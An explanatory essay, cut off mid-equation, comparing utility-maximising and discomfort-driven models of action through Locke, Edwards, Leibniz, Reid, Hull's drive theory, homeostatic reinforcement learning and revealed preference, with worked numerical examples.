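# Can Utility-Maximising and Discomfort-Driven Models of Action Be Told Apart by Evidence?

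## The two models and where they differ

A model of action is a rule for predicting what an agent will do from facts about the agent and its situation. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have relied on two in particular. On the utility-maximising model, an agent takes the act whose expected outcome ranks highest on one stable scale of value. On the discomfort-driven model, an agent takes the act it expects to relieve its most pressing present discomfort, and stays as it is if none is pressing enough. The two models often predict the same act; both, for example, predict that a hungry person will eat. Because some scale of value will fit nearly any list of choices, it is unclear what observation could favour one model over the other.

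### Locke's change of mind

John Locke defended both models within five years. In *Of Power*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he asked what determines the will, meaning what moves a person on a particular occasion to one act rather than another. In the first edition of 1689 he answered that "the greater Good is that alone which determines the Will". Canaslan (2012), in *Locke's Account of Liberty in the Essay*, quotes this sentence alongside the one that replaced it. By good Locke meant pleasure, or whatever brings pleasure, and when he was more careful he wrote that the appearance of greater good determines the will. This is an early utility-maximising model in which utility is measured by pleasure.

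The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* traces the moral objection that unsettled this view to William Molyneux, a friend whom Locke had asked for comments. If people always choose what looks best to them, then every sin is an error of the understanding, and Molyneux thought it harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he does. Locke accepted the objection. In the second edition, of 1694, he wrote that what moves us is "some (and for the most part the most pressing) uneasiness", which includes bodily pain and any disquiet of mind, such as the discomfort of wanting something one lacks. On this account, a person may admit that one good is greater than another and still not pursue it until lacking it hurts.

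Locke's main example is a drunkard who sees that his health is failing and his estate is shrinking. He knows that if he goes on he will end up without even the drink, and he admits that he stands to lose far more than a glass of wine and the chatter of a drinking club. Between bouts he resolves to stop. But at the usual hour he gets thirsty and misses his companions again, and he goes to the tavern, promising himself that this is the last time.

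The drunkard's walk to the tavern proves little by itself. A man who rates tonight's wine above next year's health would make the same walk, and he would be maximising on a scale most of us think foolish. Locke's case rests on the man's own admission that the good he gives up is greater, and on the way his resolve gives out at a particular hour. Even this evidence is compatible with the older, maximising view. Viljanen (2024), in *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, points out that Locke's later editions keep a list of the ways people misjudge, including a habit of underrating the future compared with the present. Perhaps the drunkard's losses look small to him in the evening. Locke denied this, insisting that the man has them in view as he goes. To settle the matter, we would have to know what he judged at that moment, which we can't learn from his morning resolutions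 or his evening route.

Locke also argued more generally that any pain spoils happiness, so getting rid of pain must be the first step towards it. An absent good, he added, cannot act on the mind because it is absent, whereas uneasiness is already present. Finally, he argued that if the greater good in view governed the will, nobody who thought heaven possible would pursue anything else. The arithmetic behind this last argument is sound, because an infinite good multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and riches or honour could never outweigh it. People who believe in heaven plainly spend most of their time on other things. But the argument applies only to a maximiser who values heaven infinitely and does not discount for delay. One who gives heaven a large finite value, or who cares less about what is far off, can pursue riches without contradiction.

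### Two qualifications that blunt the predictions

Someone who goes on dancing because the dancing is delightful, with no discomfort to relieve, would not show Locke's second answer to be wrong. Locke wrote that uneasiness is the motive to change, while the motive for continuing in a state or an action is present satisfaction in it. In section 40 of the chapter, as IntraText numbers it, he goes further and applies the rule of uneasiness even to the dancer, because people keep up an enjoyable action out of a desire to continue it and a fear of losing it. His account can therefore explain why a contented person carries on in two ways, by their satisfaction and by a faint uneasiness about the action ending.

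Locke's account also allows for someone who ignores a pressing discomfort for the sake of a distant good, so such a case would not count against it. He held that the most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always", because the mind can usually hold a desire back from action while it examines the desire's object and weighs it against others. Scholars call this the doctrine of suspension. The exception already appears beside the rule in the outline of the new sections that Locke sent to Molyneux in July 1693, which Canaslan reprints.

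Suspension would do limited damage if it only delayed action, but Locke also held that thinking about an absent good long and often enough can create a desire for it, and with that desire an uneasiness that competes with the others. In Viljanen's example, a scholar worried about an unfinished conference talk gets a call from a neighbour offering beer and a televised game. The beer would ease the stress, but the scholar remembers the hangover after the previous game night, feels close to panic at the thought of repeating it before the talk, and declines. On Viljanen's reading, the scholar's judgment has changed which uneasiness is strongest. An economist would describe the same evening as a comparison of expected outcomes, which would fit just as well.

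Locke can explain the contented dancer, the weak drunkard and the prudent scholar by appealing to present satisfaction and suspension. This makes his account hard to test, because it gives no way to tell how uneasy a person is except by what the person goes on to do. The account is easier to test where a person lacks the power of suspension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Locke as denying that we have this power when the question is whether to continue or stop, right now, something we are already doing. The account would also be much easier to test if psychologists could measure uneasiness before the choice. Hunger and thirst are the obvious candidates, and psychologists went on to study them.

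### Drives and votes

The psychologist Clark Hull gave the discomfort-driven model its best-known scientific form in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), a history of the field, explains that in this model a bodily need produces a drive, an unpleasant state that pushes the animal to act, and reward is the reduction of that drive. Psychologists call this kind of learning negative reinforcement, in which an animal comes to repeat an act because the act ended or reduced something unpleasant.

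In 1949 Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, restated the theory as a set of equations. The tendency to make a learned response is a product,

$$E = D \times V \times K \times J \times H,$$

where $D$ is drive, $V$ depends on the intensity of the stimulus that signals the response, $K$ grows with the size of the food reward, $J$ shrinks as the reward comes later, and $H$ is the strength of the habit. No response occurs unless $E$ clears a threshold, and when several incompatible responses clear it, the strongest one wins. Hull even put hours on the drive. After food is withdrawn it climbs to a maximum at about 59 hours and then declines, reaching the threshold again at around 100, as starvation weakens the animal.

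Because the terms in Hull's equation are multiplied, an animal with no drive does nothing, however large the reward. But $K$ is one of those terms, so among animals that do have a drive, a bigger reward produces a stronger response. Hull's theory thus already includes some incentive value, the pull of an outcome itself as distinct from the push of a discomfort. Hull's animal also doesn't need to predict anything, since it repeats whatever has accompanied relief in the past, whereas Locke's agent judges which uneasiness it can remove.

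*The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, presents a more recent version. It treats the mind as a collection of control systems, called governors, each of which keeps some quantity near a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. Each governor has an error signal, the gap between its quantity and the target, and votes on what the body does next. The strength of its vote depends on the size of the error, so a very thirsty animal has a thirst governor with many votes. A gate sets weak votes to zero, so a person who is very slightly lonely does not leave the house. An act may also have to beat its nearest rival by some margin. On this account, happiness is a by-product of correcting errors, and no governor votes for it.

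Slime Mold Time Mold presents the details as speculation, and two of them move the model away from Locke's rule. First, governors can pool their votes, as when the hungers for salt, fat and calories all support eating a hamburger. Second, governors can vote on errors that have not happened yet. The pain governor opposes touching a hot stove even when pain is at zero, so Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that votes may follow the predicted change in error rather than its present size.

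### The two rules

A choice record lists the options an agent had on each occasion and the one it took. The drunkard's record would show that he repeatedly chose the tavern over home, but would leave out his thirst, his promises and the time of day. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. To rationalise a choice record is to find a utility function that the recorded choices would maximise, meaning that the chosen option always scores at least as high as the others available. Finding such a function does not show that the agent consulted it or anything like it.

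Two models are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data in every case under consideration, so their equivalence depends on which cases are considered. Two models that predict the same entries in a choice record are equivalent with respect to that record, even if they predict different results when an experimenter puts water straight into an animal's stomach.

The utility-maximising rule is short. For each available act $a$, list the outcomes $o$ it might lead to, multiply the utility of each by its probability given the act, and add up:

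$$EU(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

The agent takes the act with the highest total. This rule can be tested because $U$ stays the same from one occasion to the next. Some theorists relax this assumption and use a state-dependent utility, a function whose values change with the agent's condition, so that soup scores higher for a hungry agent than for a full one. The change is reasonable, since soup benefits a hungry agent more, but each additional way $U$ can vary makes the model harder to refute.

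The discomfort-driven rule requires targets as well as values. For each need $i$, let the deficit $d_i$ be the distance between the current and target levels of the thing needed, and let $w_i$ be a weight that puts different needs on a common scale, so that the agent can compare a shortage of water with a shortage of warmth. The agent then proceeds in steps.

1. It finds the need $k$ with the largest weighted deficit $w_k d_k$.
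2. If $w_k d_k$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, it stays as it is.
3. Otherwise it takes the act that it expects to reduce $d_k$ the most.

Locke would restrict the competition at the first step to uneasinesses that the agent judges it can remove at the time (section 41 in the IntraText edition). A person with a great but incurable pain may therefore still attend to lesser matters.

Both maximisers and discomfort-driven agents sometimes do nothing, but for different reasons. A maximiser stays put when no action has a higher expected utility than staying put, so its inaction depends on the net gain from acting. A discomfort-driven agent stays put when its present deficit is below the threshold $\theta$. The two can be distinguished by offering a comfortable agent something delightful that requires no effort or sacrifice, which only a maximiser would be moved to take.

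### Direction, timing and selection

That free offer tests whether agents move towards gains or only away from discomforts. A maximiser accepts anything that raises its total, while a discomfort-driven agent ignores the offer if all its deficits are below the threshold. Locke described such indifference in a studious man who is never tempted by fine sauces or delicious wine, but eats whatever wholesome food is available once hunger makes him uneasy. Adding the same constant to every value of $U$ leaves every choice unchanged, so a utility function alone does not distinguish escaping misery from getting more of a good thing. That distinction comes from the targets. Some philosophers reply that relief is itself a good, and so count it as another gain.

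The two models differ in timing. A maximiser weighs all the outcomes it expects, including tomorrow's thirst, while a discomfort-driven agent weighs only the deficits it has now. The discomfort-driven agent has to predict which act will bring relief, but a need it does not yet feel does not affect its choice. A person who packs water for a walk before feeling thirsty therefore seems to contradict the discomfort rule. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, whose own model starts from Hull's theory, lists such anticipation among the classical theory's failures. Locke would answer that the thought of future thirst makes the walker uneasy now. That answer is hard to refute, and equally hard to confirm unless someone can detect the uneasiness separately. A governor that votes on predicted error can explain the packing without present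 uneasiness, but the discomfort it relieves is then a predicted one.

The two models differ in selection, meaning how many needs influence a single choice. Under the discomfort rule, only the largest need decides. A maximiser weighs all needs together, so a moderate benefit to several can outweigh a large benefit to one. Hull's theory falls between the two. The animal makes only the strongest response, but Hull also held that at least some drives partly energise habits learned under other drives, so a thirsty animal's hunger may add to its vigour.

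An agent can fit one model in direction and the other in selection. A creature could care only about relief but add up relief across all its needs, or it could serve one need at a time and still plan for next week. Evidence about packing water therefore bears on timing but doesn't settle selection, and an animal eating dessert on a full stomach is evidence about direction but provides little evidence about timing.

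### A drink or a soup

A small example isolates selection. An agent has a thirst of 6 and a hunger of 5, equally weighted and both well above the threshold. It can have a drink, which relieves thirst by 3, or a bowl of soup, which relieves thirst by 2 and hunger by 4.

An agent that follows the discomfort rule attends to thirst, the larger deficit, and takes the drink because it relieves thirst by 3, while the soup relieves it by 2. An agent that adds up relief takes the soup because its total relief is 6, compared with 3 for the drink. Both agents care only about relief and consider only present needs, so their disagreement doesn't depend on direction or timing. If the deficits are swapped, so that thirst is 5 and hunger is 6, both agents take the soup. The discomfort-driven agent now attends to hunger, which the drink doesn't relieve, and the adding agent still gets more total relief from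 the soup.

| Thirst | Hunger | Discomfort rule | Adding up relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | drink | soup |
| 5 | 6 | soup | soup |

An observer could not tell which agent was which from the swapped case alone. A tally of what each agent consumed would not help either if each could have one serving of food and one of drink. Both would finish with a thirst of 1 and a hunger of 1, though they would have taken the servings in a different order.

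The discomfort rule concerns the deficit that is worst now. An agent that instead minimised its worst remaining deficit would take the soup in the first case, since soup leaves it with deficits of 4 and 1 while the drink leaves it with 3 and 5. The vote-by-error model's prediction depends on how the governors vote. If each governor backs only its favourite act and the strongest bid wins, the agent chooses the drink by 6 votes to 5, or dithers because the margin is too small. If governors can put all their votes behind every act that helps them, soup gets 11 votes and the drink 6. Slime Mold Time Mold considers both procedures and thinks it more likely that governors support many acts at once.

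A maximiser with one stable scale can copy the discomfort-driven agent's switch from drink to soup, but not if it adds up relief with fixed weights. With fixed weights, it takes the drink in both cases if it values relieving one unit of thirst more than relieving four units of hunger, and the soup in both if it values it less. Suppose instead that the disutility of leftover thirst rises unevenly, from 2 at a thirst of 2 and 3 at a thirst of 3 to 13 at a thirst of 4, while the disutility of leftover hunger equals its level. At a starting thirst of 6 and hunger of 5, the total disutility is 8 after the drink and 14 after the soup, so the maximiser takes the drink. When the starting levels are swapped, the total is 8 after the drink and 5 after the soup, so it takes the soup.

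The models also predict different choices in a third case, where thirst stays at 6 and hunger rises to 7. The discomfort-driven agent switches to soup, while the maximiser still drinks because the drink has a disutility of 10 and the soup 16. If a leftover hunger of 7 has a disutility of 20 instead of 7, the maximiser takes the soup too.

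## Arguments that the two models are the same

Several writers have argued that the two models agree without adjustment because relieving a discomfort is the same as pursuing a good. Early readers of Locke argued this from the meanings of the words, and later theorists have used algebra and, in one case, a proof about learning.

### Relief as a kind of good

Jonathan Edwards, a theologian in colonial New England, took up Locke's question in *Freedom of the Will* (1754; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2006) and argued that the strongest motive determines the will. By a motive he meant everything that moves the mind towards a particular choice, whether one consideration or many together. In the section *Concerning the Determination of the Will*, he reasons that nothing can attract the mind unless it appears good, that "good" here means agreeable, and that getting rid of something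 disagreeable is itself agreeable. Locke's uneasy person wants to get rid of the uneasiness, so on Edwards's reading that person is following the greatest apparent good. Locke's later rule, that uneasiness determines the will, then looks like a special case of his abandoned rule that the greatest apparent good determines it.

The best thing on offer doesn't always relieve the most pressing discomfort, even though every relief may well be a good. When thirst is the larger need, Locke's rule picks the drink, although the soup brings more relief in total and so is the greater good. Similarly, Edwards's person accepts a free delicacy that Locke's comfortable person has no motive to take.

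Edwards avoids such conflicts by tying agreeableness to the choice itself. He too discusses a drunkard, who judges that the misery to come will be worse than going without a drink now. Edwards accepts that judgment, but says the man is choosing between drinking and not drinking, not between a present pleasure and a future misery. If the man drinks, then drinking appeared more agreeable to him at that moment, all things considered. Edwards thus keeps the phrase "greatest apparent good" but changes what it refers to. His account concedes most of what Locke wanted in 1694, since both men think that a person can judge one good to be greater and pursue another. Edwards says outright that the will does not always follow reason's judgment about what is best over a whole life.

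Edwards prefers to say that the will "is as" the greatest apparent good, rather than that this good determines it, because appearing most agreeable and being preferred "seem scarcely distinct". Elsewhere in the book he argues that willing something does not differ from preferring it or being best pleased with it. Locke had objected that a man may prefer flying to walking and yet never will to fly. Edwards replied that such a man does not prefer any movement of his limbs now open to him, because he does not expect it to make him fly. If choosing, preferring and finding most agreeable are the same, then the claim that people choose what appears most agreeable means only that they choose what they choose. It fits both a drunkard who drinks and one who abstains, and it would also fit an agent that followed Locke's rule exactly.

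The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *The Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788) that if we measure a motive's strength by whether it wins, it is trivially true that the strongest motive wins, and nothing follows from it. He therefore proposed two separate measures. We can measure appetites and passions by how much effort it takes to resist them, and reasons by how far they serve duty and real happiness. By either measure, the strongest motive sometimes loses. Someone who resists a strong craving acts on a motive that is weaker by the first measure, and someone who gives in acts on one that is weaker by the second.

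Edwards put appetite and reason on one scale, where reason's verdict adds weight to one side or the other. He could therefore reply that his claim is about the total, so the fact that neither appetite nor reason wins every time doesn't refute it. But he would then need to give a rule for working out the total.

Edwards held that, other things being equal, a pleasure is more agreeable if it is nearer, more certain or more vividly imagined. Suppose that agreeableness were the product of a good's judged size, its probability and the liveliness of the idea, with liveliness running from 0 to 1. Good health, with a size of 100, a probability of 0.9 and a liveliness of 0.05, would score 4.5. A certain and fully vivid glass of wine with a size of 5 would score 5, so the person would choose the wine. This theory could be shown false if someone measured liveliness before the choice. But it would be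 an ordinary utility-maximising model with one extra factor, and its prediction would differ from that of Locke's rule in the soup example. Edwards said only that the factors are "some way compounded", and he added temperament, education and passing mood as further influences, so his theory can fit any choice.

### Discomforts that nobody notices

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote *New Essays on Human Understanding* in 1704 as a dialogue between a speaker who presents Locke's views and one who replies for Leibniz. Leibniz praises Locke's account of uneasiness but revises it. He held that we are moved mostly by urges too faint to notice, which he called disquiet and which would be suffering if they were stronger. Hunger, for example, is appetite that has grown until it hurts. In his view, a person who turns left at the end of a lane without knowing why has followed the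 balance of many such urges. He compared the body to a clock, whose balance wheel is called *Unruhe* in German, a word that also means disquiet.

Leibniz's account of pleasure makes it hard to separate the pursuit of pleasure from the relief of discomfort. Each small urge meets a small obstacle, overcoming it brings a slight satisfaction, and these satisfactions add up to a pleasure that we notice. Markku Roinila's *Leibniz on Hope* describes pleasure and pain on this view as sums of inclinations that point in one direction. Disquiet is present in hope and joy as well as in fear. Leibniz could therefore hold that disquiet spurs us on even when we seem most calm, and still keep the old axiom that the will pursues the greatest good it can detect. He thought that people who neglect a good they acknowledge have only "blind thoughts" about it, using the words as an algebraist uses symbols, without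 a vivid sense of what they stand for. This resembles Edwards's point about liveliness.

The comfortable person who accepts a free delicacy could be evidence against Locke's rule, but not against a rule based on Leibniz's disquiet. Locke's uneasiness is something people feel, so if someone sincerely reported being perfectly at ease and then reached for the delicacy, that would count against his rule. Leibniz's disquiet includes urges too faint to notice, so whenever a person acts without feeling any discomfort, a defender can say that the discomfort was too small to feel. Edwards's broad sense of "agreeable" protects the maximising model from the example of the drunkard in the same way.

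Neither Locke nor Edwards could have accepted a defence based on unconscious pleasure and pain. Roinila notes that Locke thought the idea absurd. Edwards's *Concerning the Determination of the Will* states that whatever lies wholly outside the mind's view cannot affect the mind at all. Anyone who combines Edwards with Leibniz to prove the models equivalent therefore has to give up a premise of one or the other.

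Reid rejected unnoticed motives too. He argued that a man who has to pay a shilling may own two hundred equally good ones, and will hand one over without any motive for picking that one. Reid thought it was arbitrary to suppose a hidden motive, and compared it to supposing that an argument convinced someone though it never entered his thoughts. The comparison seems weak, since a cold draught can make people shift in their chairs without persuading them of anything.

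His complaint about evidence is better. Leibniz's favourite analogy was the roar of the sea, which is made up of the sounds of single waves. The analogy shows that faint parts can add up to something we notice, but not that faint discomforts lie behind every choice. Supporting that claim would take evidence of the discomfort besides the behaviour it is supposed to explain, just as a blood test can reveal dehydration in a person who does not feel thirsty.

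Even if we grant Leibniz his disquiets, they do not lead to Locke's rule that the most pressing one determines action. Leibniz objected that the most pressing disquiet may be stronger than any single rival but weaker than all of them combined. He compared the mind to a meeting, where arranging the order of the votes can give a favoured faction its majority. An agent built on his principles would add up its discomforts and therefore take the soup.

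### Turning the scale upside down

A third argument is purely formal. Suppose an agent's utility function has a maximum, $M$, and define the discomfort of an outcome as the amount by which it falls short:

$$\delta(o) = M - U(o).$$

If an act has uncertain results, its expected discomfort is $M - EU(a)$. Since $M$ is the same for every act, the act with the highest expected utility always has the lowest expected discomfort. Suppose $M$ is 10 and the agent gives an evening at home a utility of 4 and an evening at the tavern a utility of 7. The discomforts are then 6 and 3, so the agent goes to the tavern under either model. Conversely, an agent that minimises expected discomfort is maximising the negative of that discomfort.

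The algebra is correct, so the only thing to dispute is whether such a shortfall should be called discomfort. Locke had already denied that it should. In Leibniz's dialogue, Locke's view is that the lack of a good does not always hurt in proportion to the size of the good, because people can think about an absent good without pain, whereas pain always produces an equally strong desire. Under the formal definition, every absent good hurts exactly in proportion to its size, so a contented farmer whose life has a utility of 60, on a scale where the best possible life has 100, suffers a discomfort of 40 even if she has never wished for anything else.

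The definition also requires a maximum, and Leibniz doubted that there is one. He was inclined to think that pleasure can increase forever, which would leave no best outcome from which to measure the shortfall. We could instead measure from the best option in the choice record, but then the amount of discomfort depends on which options are listed. If a cook adds a dessert with a utility of 15 to a menu whose best dish had 10, the discomfort of every old dish rises by 5, though nobody's body or mood has changed. The old dishes keep their ranking, which is all the formal argument requires, but a quantity that changes in this way is unlikely to be something people feel.

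The discomfort-driven rule also has a threshold, which the formal argument leaves out. If an agent's present state has a utility of 8 out of 10 and it is offered a free improvement to 10, a maximiser and an agent that minimises its shortfall will both accept. An agent that acts only on discomforts of 3 or more will ignore the offer, because its discomfort is 2. Reversing the sign of a utility function therefore turns a maximiser into an agent that tries to eliminate every shortfall, however small. Even subtracting a constant from the score can change what an agent does if it collects that score at every moment and can end its task early, because the constant makes continuing more or less attractive.

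### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can over time. Theories of homeostasis describe how an animal keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar near a target, or set point. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) joined the two by defining reward in terms of the animal's needs. On this definition, an agent that maximises reward over time also minimises its departures from the set point over time. Keramati and Gutkin developed the model further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

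The model first combines all the animal's deficits into a single drive. If $h_i$ is the present level of the $i$-th quantity and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the drive is

$$D = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}.$$

The exponents $m$ and $n$ control how sharply the drive grows as the deficits grow. When both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line distance, so an animal with a thirst of 3 and a hunger of 4 has a drive of 5. The reward for an outcome is the resulting drop in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. A meal that takes the drive from 10 to 4 has a reward of 6, and one that leaves the animal overfull can have a negative reward.

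Keramati and Gutkin's agent discounts the future, multiplying a reward that comes $t$ steps later by $g^t$, where $g$ is below 1. Its total reward is

$$R = (D_0 - D_1) + g(D_1 - D_2) + g^2(D_2 - D_3) + \dots$$

Every drive after the first appears twice in this sum. $D_1$ appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by $g$, which leaves $-(1-g)D_1$. In the same way, $D_2$ leaves $-g(1-g)D_2$. Collecting the terms, and assuming that the path ends at the set point, where the drive is zero, gives

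$$R = D_0 - (1-g)\left(D_1 + gD_2 + g^2D_3 + \dots\right).$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, and $1-g$ is positive. So the policy (the rule for choosing acts) that maximises $R$ is the one that minimises the sum in brackets, which is the discounted total of future drives. The proof holds for any $g$ below 1.

An agent can go from a drive of 10 to a drive of 0 directly, or by a route that first raises the drive above 10.

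| Drive over time | Rewards | Total reward, $g = 1$ | Total reward, $g = 0.9$ | Discounted later drives, $g = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 6, 4 | 10 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 10, 12, 4, 0 | −2, 8, 4 | 10 | 8.44 | 15.6 |

With discounting, the direct path has both the larger total reward and the smaller total drive. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 10 on either path, because any reward lost when the drive rises is regained when it falls again. The total depends only on the starting and finishing drives, so a reward-maximising agent has no reason to avoid a detour, even one that takes it close to death. The equivalence fails in this case, because an agent that minimised the undiscounted sum of its later drives would still prefer the direct path, where the sum is 4, to the detour, where it is 16.

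Their 2014 paper illustrates this with a hill walk between a fixed drop-off point and a fixed pick-up point, where height stands for drive. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes down at once and stays at the bottom as long as possible. The paper adds that, without discounting, the summed height depends only on the two end points. That is true of the summed changes in height, which the reward measures, but the sum of the heights themselves still depends on the route.

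Keramati and Gutkin conclude that discounting has a biological purpose, because an animal that seeks reward must discount it to stay stable. But that conclusion depends on how they define reward. An agent penalised directly for its drive at each step would choose the direct path without discounting.

A small change to the definition of the reward, to $D_t - gD_{t+1}$, removes the agent's preference between the paths. The agent now discounts the later drive inside the reward as well. The discounted rewards are 6.4 and 3.6 on the direct path, and −0.8, 7.56 and 3.24 on the detour. Both sets add up to 10, as do the rewards on every other path from a drive of 10 to the set point, because the discounted drive subtracted at each step is added back at the next.

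Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general result about rewards of this form in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They assign each state $s$ a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, and show that adding a suitable difference in potential to an agent's rewards never changes which policies are best. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write this difference as $g\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next one. If the potential is minus the drive, the difference equals $D_t - gD_{t+1}$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes in reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

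Their result helps to explain why Keramati and Gutkin's theorem holds. The drop in drive splits into two parts:

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = (D_t - gD_{t+1}) - (1-g)D_{t+1}.$$

The part in the first brackets does not affect which policy is best. The agent's preference for short paths comes entirely from the other part, which penalises the drive left after each step. The theorem is thus close to the formal argument about reversing the sign of utility, applied at each step and summed over time. The penalty also shrinks as $g$ approaches 1. At $g = 0.99$, the direct path has a total reward of 9.96 and the detour about 9.84, so a small extra reward along the detour would make it the better choice.

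Keramati and Gutkin's definition has an advantage over Edwards's notion of the agreeable. They point out that psychologists have often reasoned in a circle, defining reward as whatever animals seek and then explaining that animals seek reward. A researcher can observe physiological stability without first watching what the animal chooses, so the model can make predictions that could fail. For instance, it predicts that an animal due to receive one outcome that lowers its drive by 6 and another that raises it by 6 will take the helpful one first. Starting from a drive of 10, that order has a total reward of 0.6 at $g = 0.9$, and the opposite order has −0.6.

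The drive is harder to measure than the animal's temperature or salt level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a later application of the model to salt hunger, leaves open how to observe the drive function.

### Where the theorem stops

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes maximising reward and minimising deviations as equivalent under Keramati and Gutkin's model. This is a fair summary of the result, but the proof in the 2014 paper covers only paths that end at the set point. If a path stops earlier, the two goals can favour different policies. Suppose the discount factor $g$ is 0.9, and the drive goes 10, 0, 5 on one path and 10, 4, 2 on another. The discounted later drives total 4.5 on the first path and 5.8 on the second, so an agent that minimises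 deviation takes the first. The discounted rewards total 5.5 and 7.8, so an agent that maximises reward takes the second, which leaves it with less drive at the end. In a task that never ends, the two goals favour the same policy as long as the drive stays within some limit, because discounting shrinks the final term towards zero.

The theorem also assumes that the reward an animal responds to is the true drop in its drive. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the drop from taste and smell, and that the two goals coincide only if the estimates are unbiased. On their account, an animal that works for saccharin, which has no calories, overestimates how much the saccharin will reduce its hunger. They also warn against extending the model to money, company and novelty, which do not seem to have a set point of their own.

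To model overeating, the 2014 paper adds a bonus, $T$, to the reward for especially tasty food. In the simulations, agents that start out hungry and can get only ordinary food return to their set point, while agents with tasty food of the same nutritional content settle above it. With the bonus, maximising reward no longer minimises deviation from the original set point, and the model seems to include incentive value as well as relief.

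Yet Keramati and Gutkin show that a model without the bonus can produce the same rewards. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and a portion raises the agent's level by $K$, adding a bonus of $T$ has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. Suppose an agent at its set point eats a dessert with $K = 2$ and $T = 8$. Its drive rises from 0 to 4, so its reward is the bonus of 8 minus 4, which is 4. An agent with no bonus and a set point 2 units higher starts with a drive of 4 and ends at 0, so its reward is also 4. A third agent, which underestimates its own level by 2 units, would act the same way. We could not tell just from seeing an agent eat dessert whether it liked the taste, had a higher set point or was mistaken about how full it was.

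Offering the agent two foods would narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose it takes the dessert but refuses bread with the same nutritional content. A higher target would make both worth eating, so it cannot explain the difference unless the target depends on the food.

Even where every assumption holds, the theorem compares two goals for an agent that looks equally far ahead with either. In models that use the theorem, the agent usually looks well beyond its next step. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, the agent maximises the discounted sum of all future rewards rather than the latest one. Keramati and Gutkin use the same foresight to explain why animals shiver before the cold arrives.

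An agent that responds only to its next change in drive may behave quite differently from a far-sighted maximiser. For example, if a thirsty agent with a drive of 10 rests in the shade, its drive falls to 8 and stays there for three steps, until rain brings it to 0. If it walks to a well, its drive first rises to 12, then falls to 0 and stays there. At $g = 0.9$, the walk has a total reward of 8.8 and the shade about 7.8, so a far-sighted agent walks. A short-sighted agent compares an immediate loss of 2 with an immediate gain of 2 and stays in the shade. The theorem holds for the short-sighted agent too, since the act with the highest next reward also leads to the lowest next drive. But it gives no reason to think that a short-sighted discomfort-driven agent will act like a far-sighted maximiser.

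The single combined drive also rules out Locke's way of selecting among needs. Suppose an agent has a thirst of 6 and a hunger of 5, and both exponents are 2, so its drive is about 7.8. The drink would leave a thirst of 3 and a hunger of 5, lowering the drive to about 5.8. The soup would leave a thirst of 4 and a hunger of 1, lowering it to about 4.1, so the agent takes the soup. An agent that serves only its largest need would take the drink, because it reduces thirst more. Other exponents would not change the first agent's choice, because both the larger and the smaller remaining deficit are lower after the soup. Any drive that treats thirst and hunger alike and rises with each will therefore fall further with the soup.

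## What choice records can and cannot rule out

An observer can use the drink and soup examples to tell the two models apart only if they know how thirsty and how hungry the agent is. An economist reading a shopper's receipts doesn't know this. Whether receipts alone can refute a model depends on how freely its defenders may redescribe the options after seeing the choices.

### A utility function for any record

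Suppose that Locke's drunkard goes to the tavern on Monday and Tuesday, stays at home on Wednesday and goes back on Thursday. We can assign a utility of 1 to each of these choices and 0 to everything else he could have done on those evenings. Each evening he took the option with the highest utility, so he maximised this function. The same method works for any record of choices, because each option is defined by its date and circumstances and so never comes up twice. If he had stayed at home on Thursday, we would have given that option the 1 instead, and the function would have fitted just as well. The method predicts nothing, because we can't assign the utilities for an evening until we have seen what he does.

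Even if we leave out the dates, purchase records cannot rule out utility maximisation if we allow ties. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function rationalises every set of purchases, since whatever the shopper buys is then as good as anything else.

The discomfort-driven model also has a trivial version, which fits any record of choices by assuming that the agent's strongest urge at each moment was to do exactly what they did. If the drunkard stayed in on Wednesday, for example, it assumes that his strongest urge was to stay in. Anyone who prefers Locke's rule because utility functions can fit anything must therefore specify in advance what the needs are and how they grow.

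In *The poverty of rationality*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2011), accepts that any consistent pattern of choice maximises some function. He thinks this proves nothing about how people think, but he has no objection to describing choices that way. His objection is to a shift in the meaning of "rational". The macroeconomist Stephen Williamson had argued that any behaviour with some regularity counts as rational, while also defending models in which people are far-sighted and self-interested. Evidence could refute the claim that people are far-sighted and self-interested but not the claim about regularity, so the second claim does not support the first. The meaning of Edwards's "greatest apparent good" can shift in the same way, from what people value to whatever they choose.

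### Fixing the options in advance

The maximising hypothesis gains content once we describe the options before looking at the choices and give an option the same utility each time it comes up. Suppose we call the options simply bread, water and a blanket. An agent takes bread over water, water over the blanket, and the blanket over bread, and in the first of these choices it was not indifferent. A utility function that fitted all three would need

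$$U(\text{bread}) > U(\text{water}) \geq U(\text{blanket}) \geq U(\text{bread}),$$

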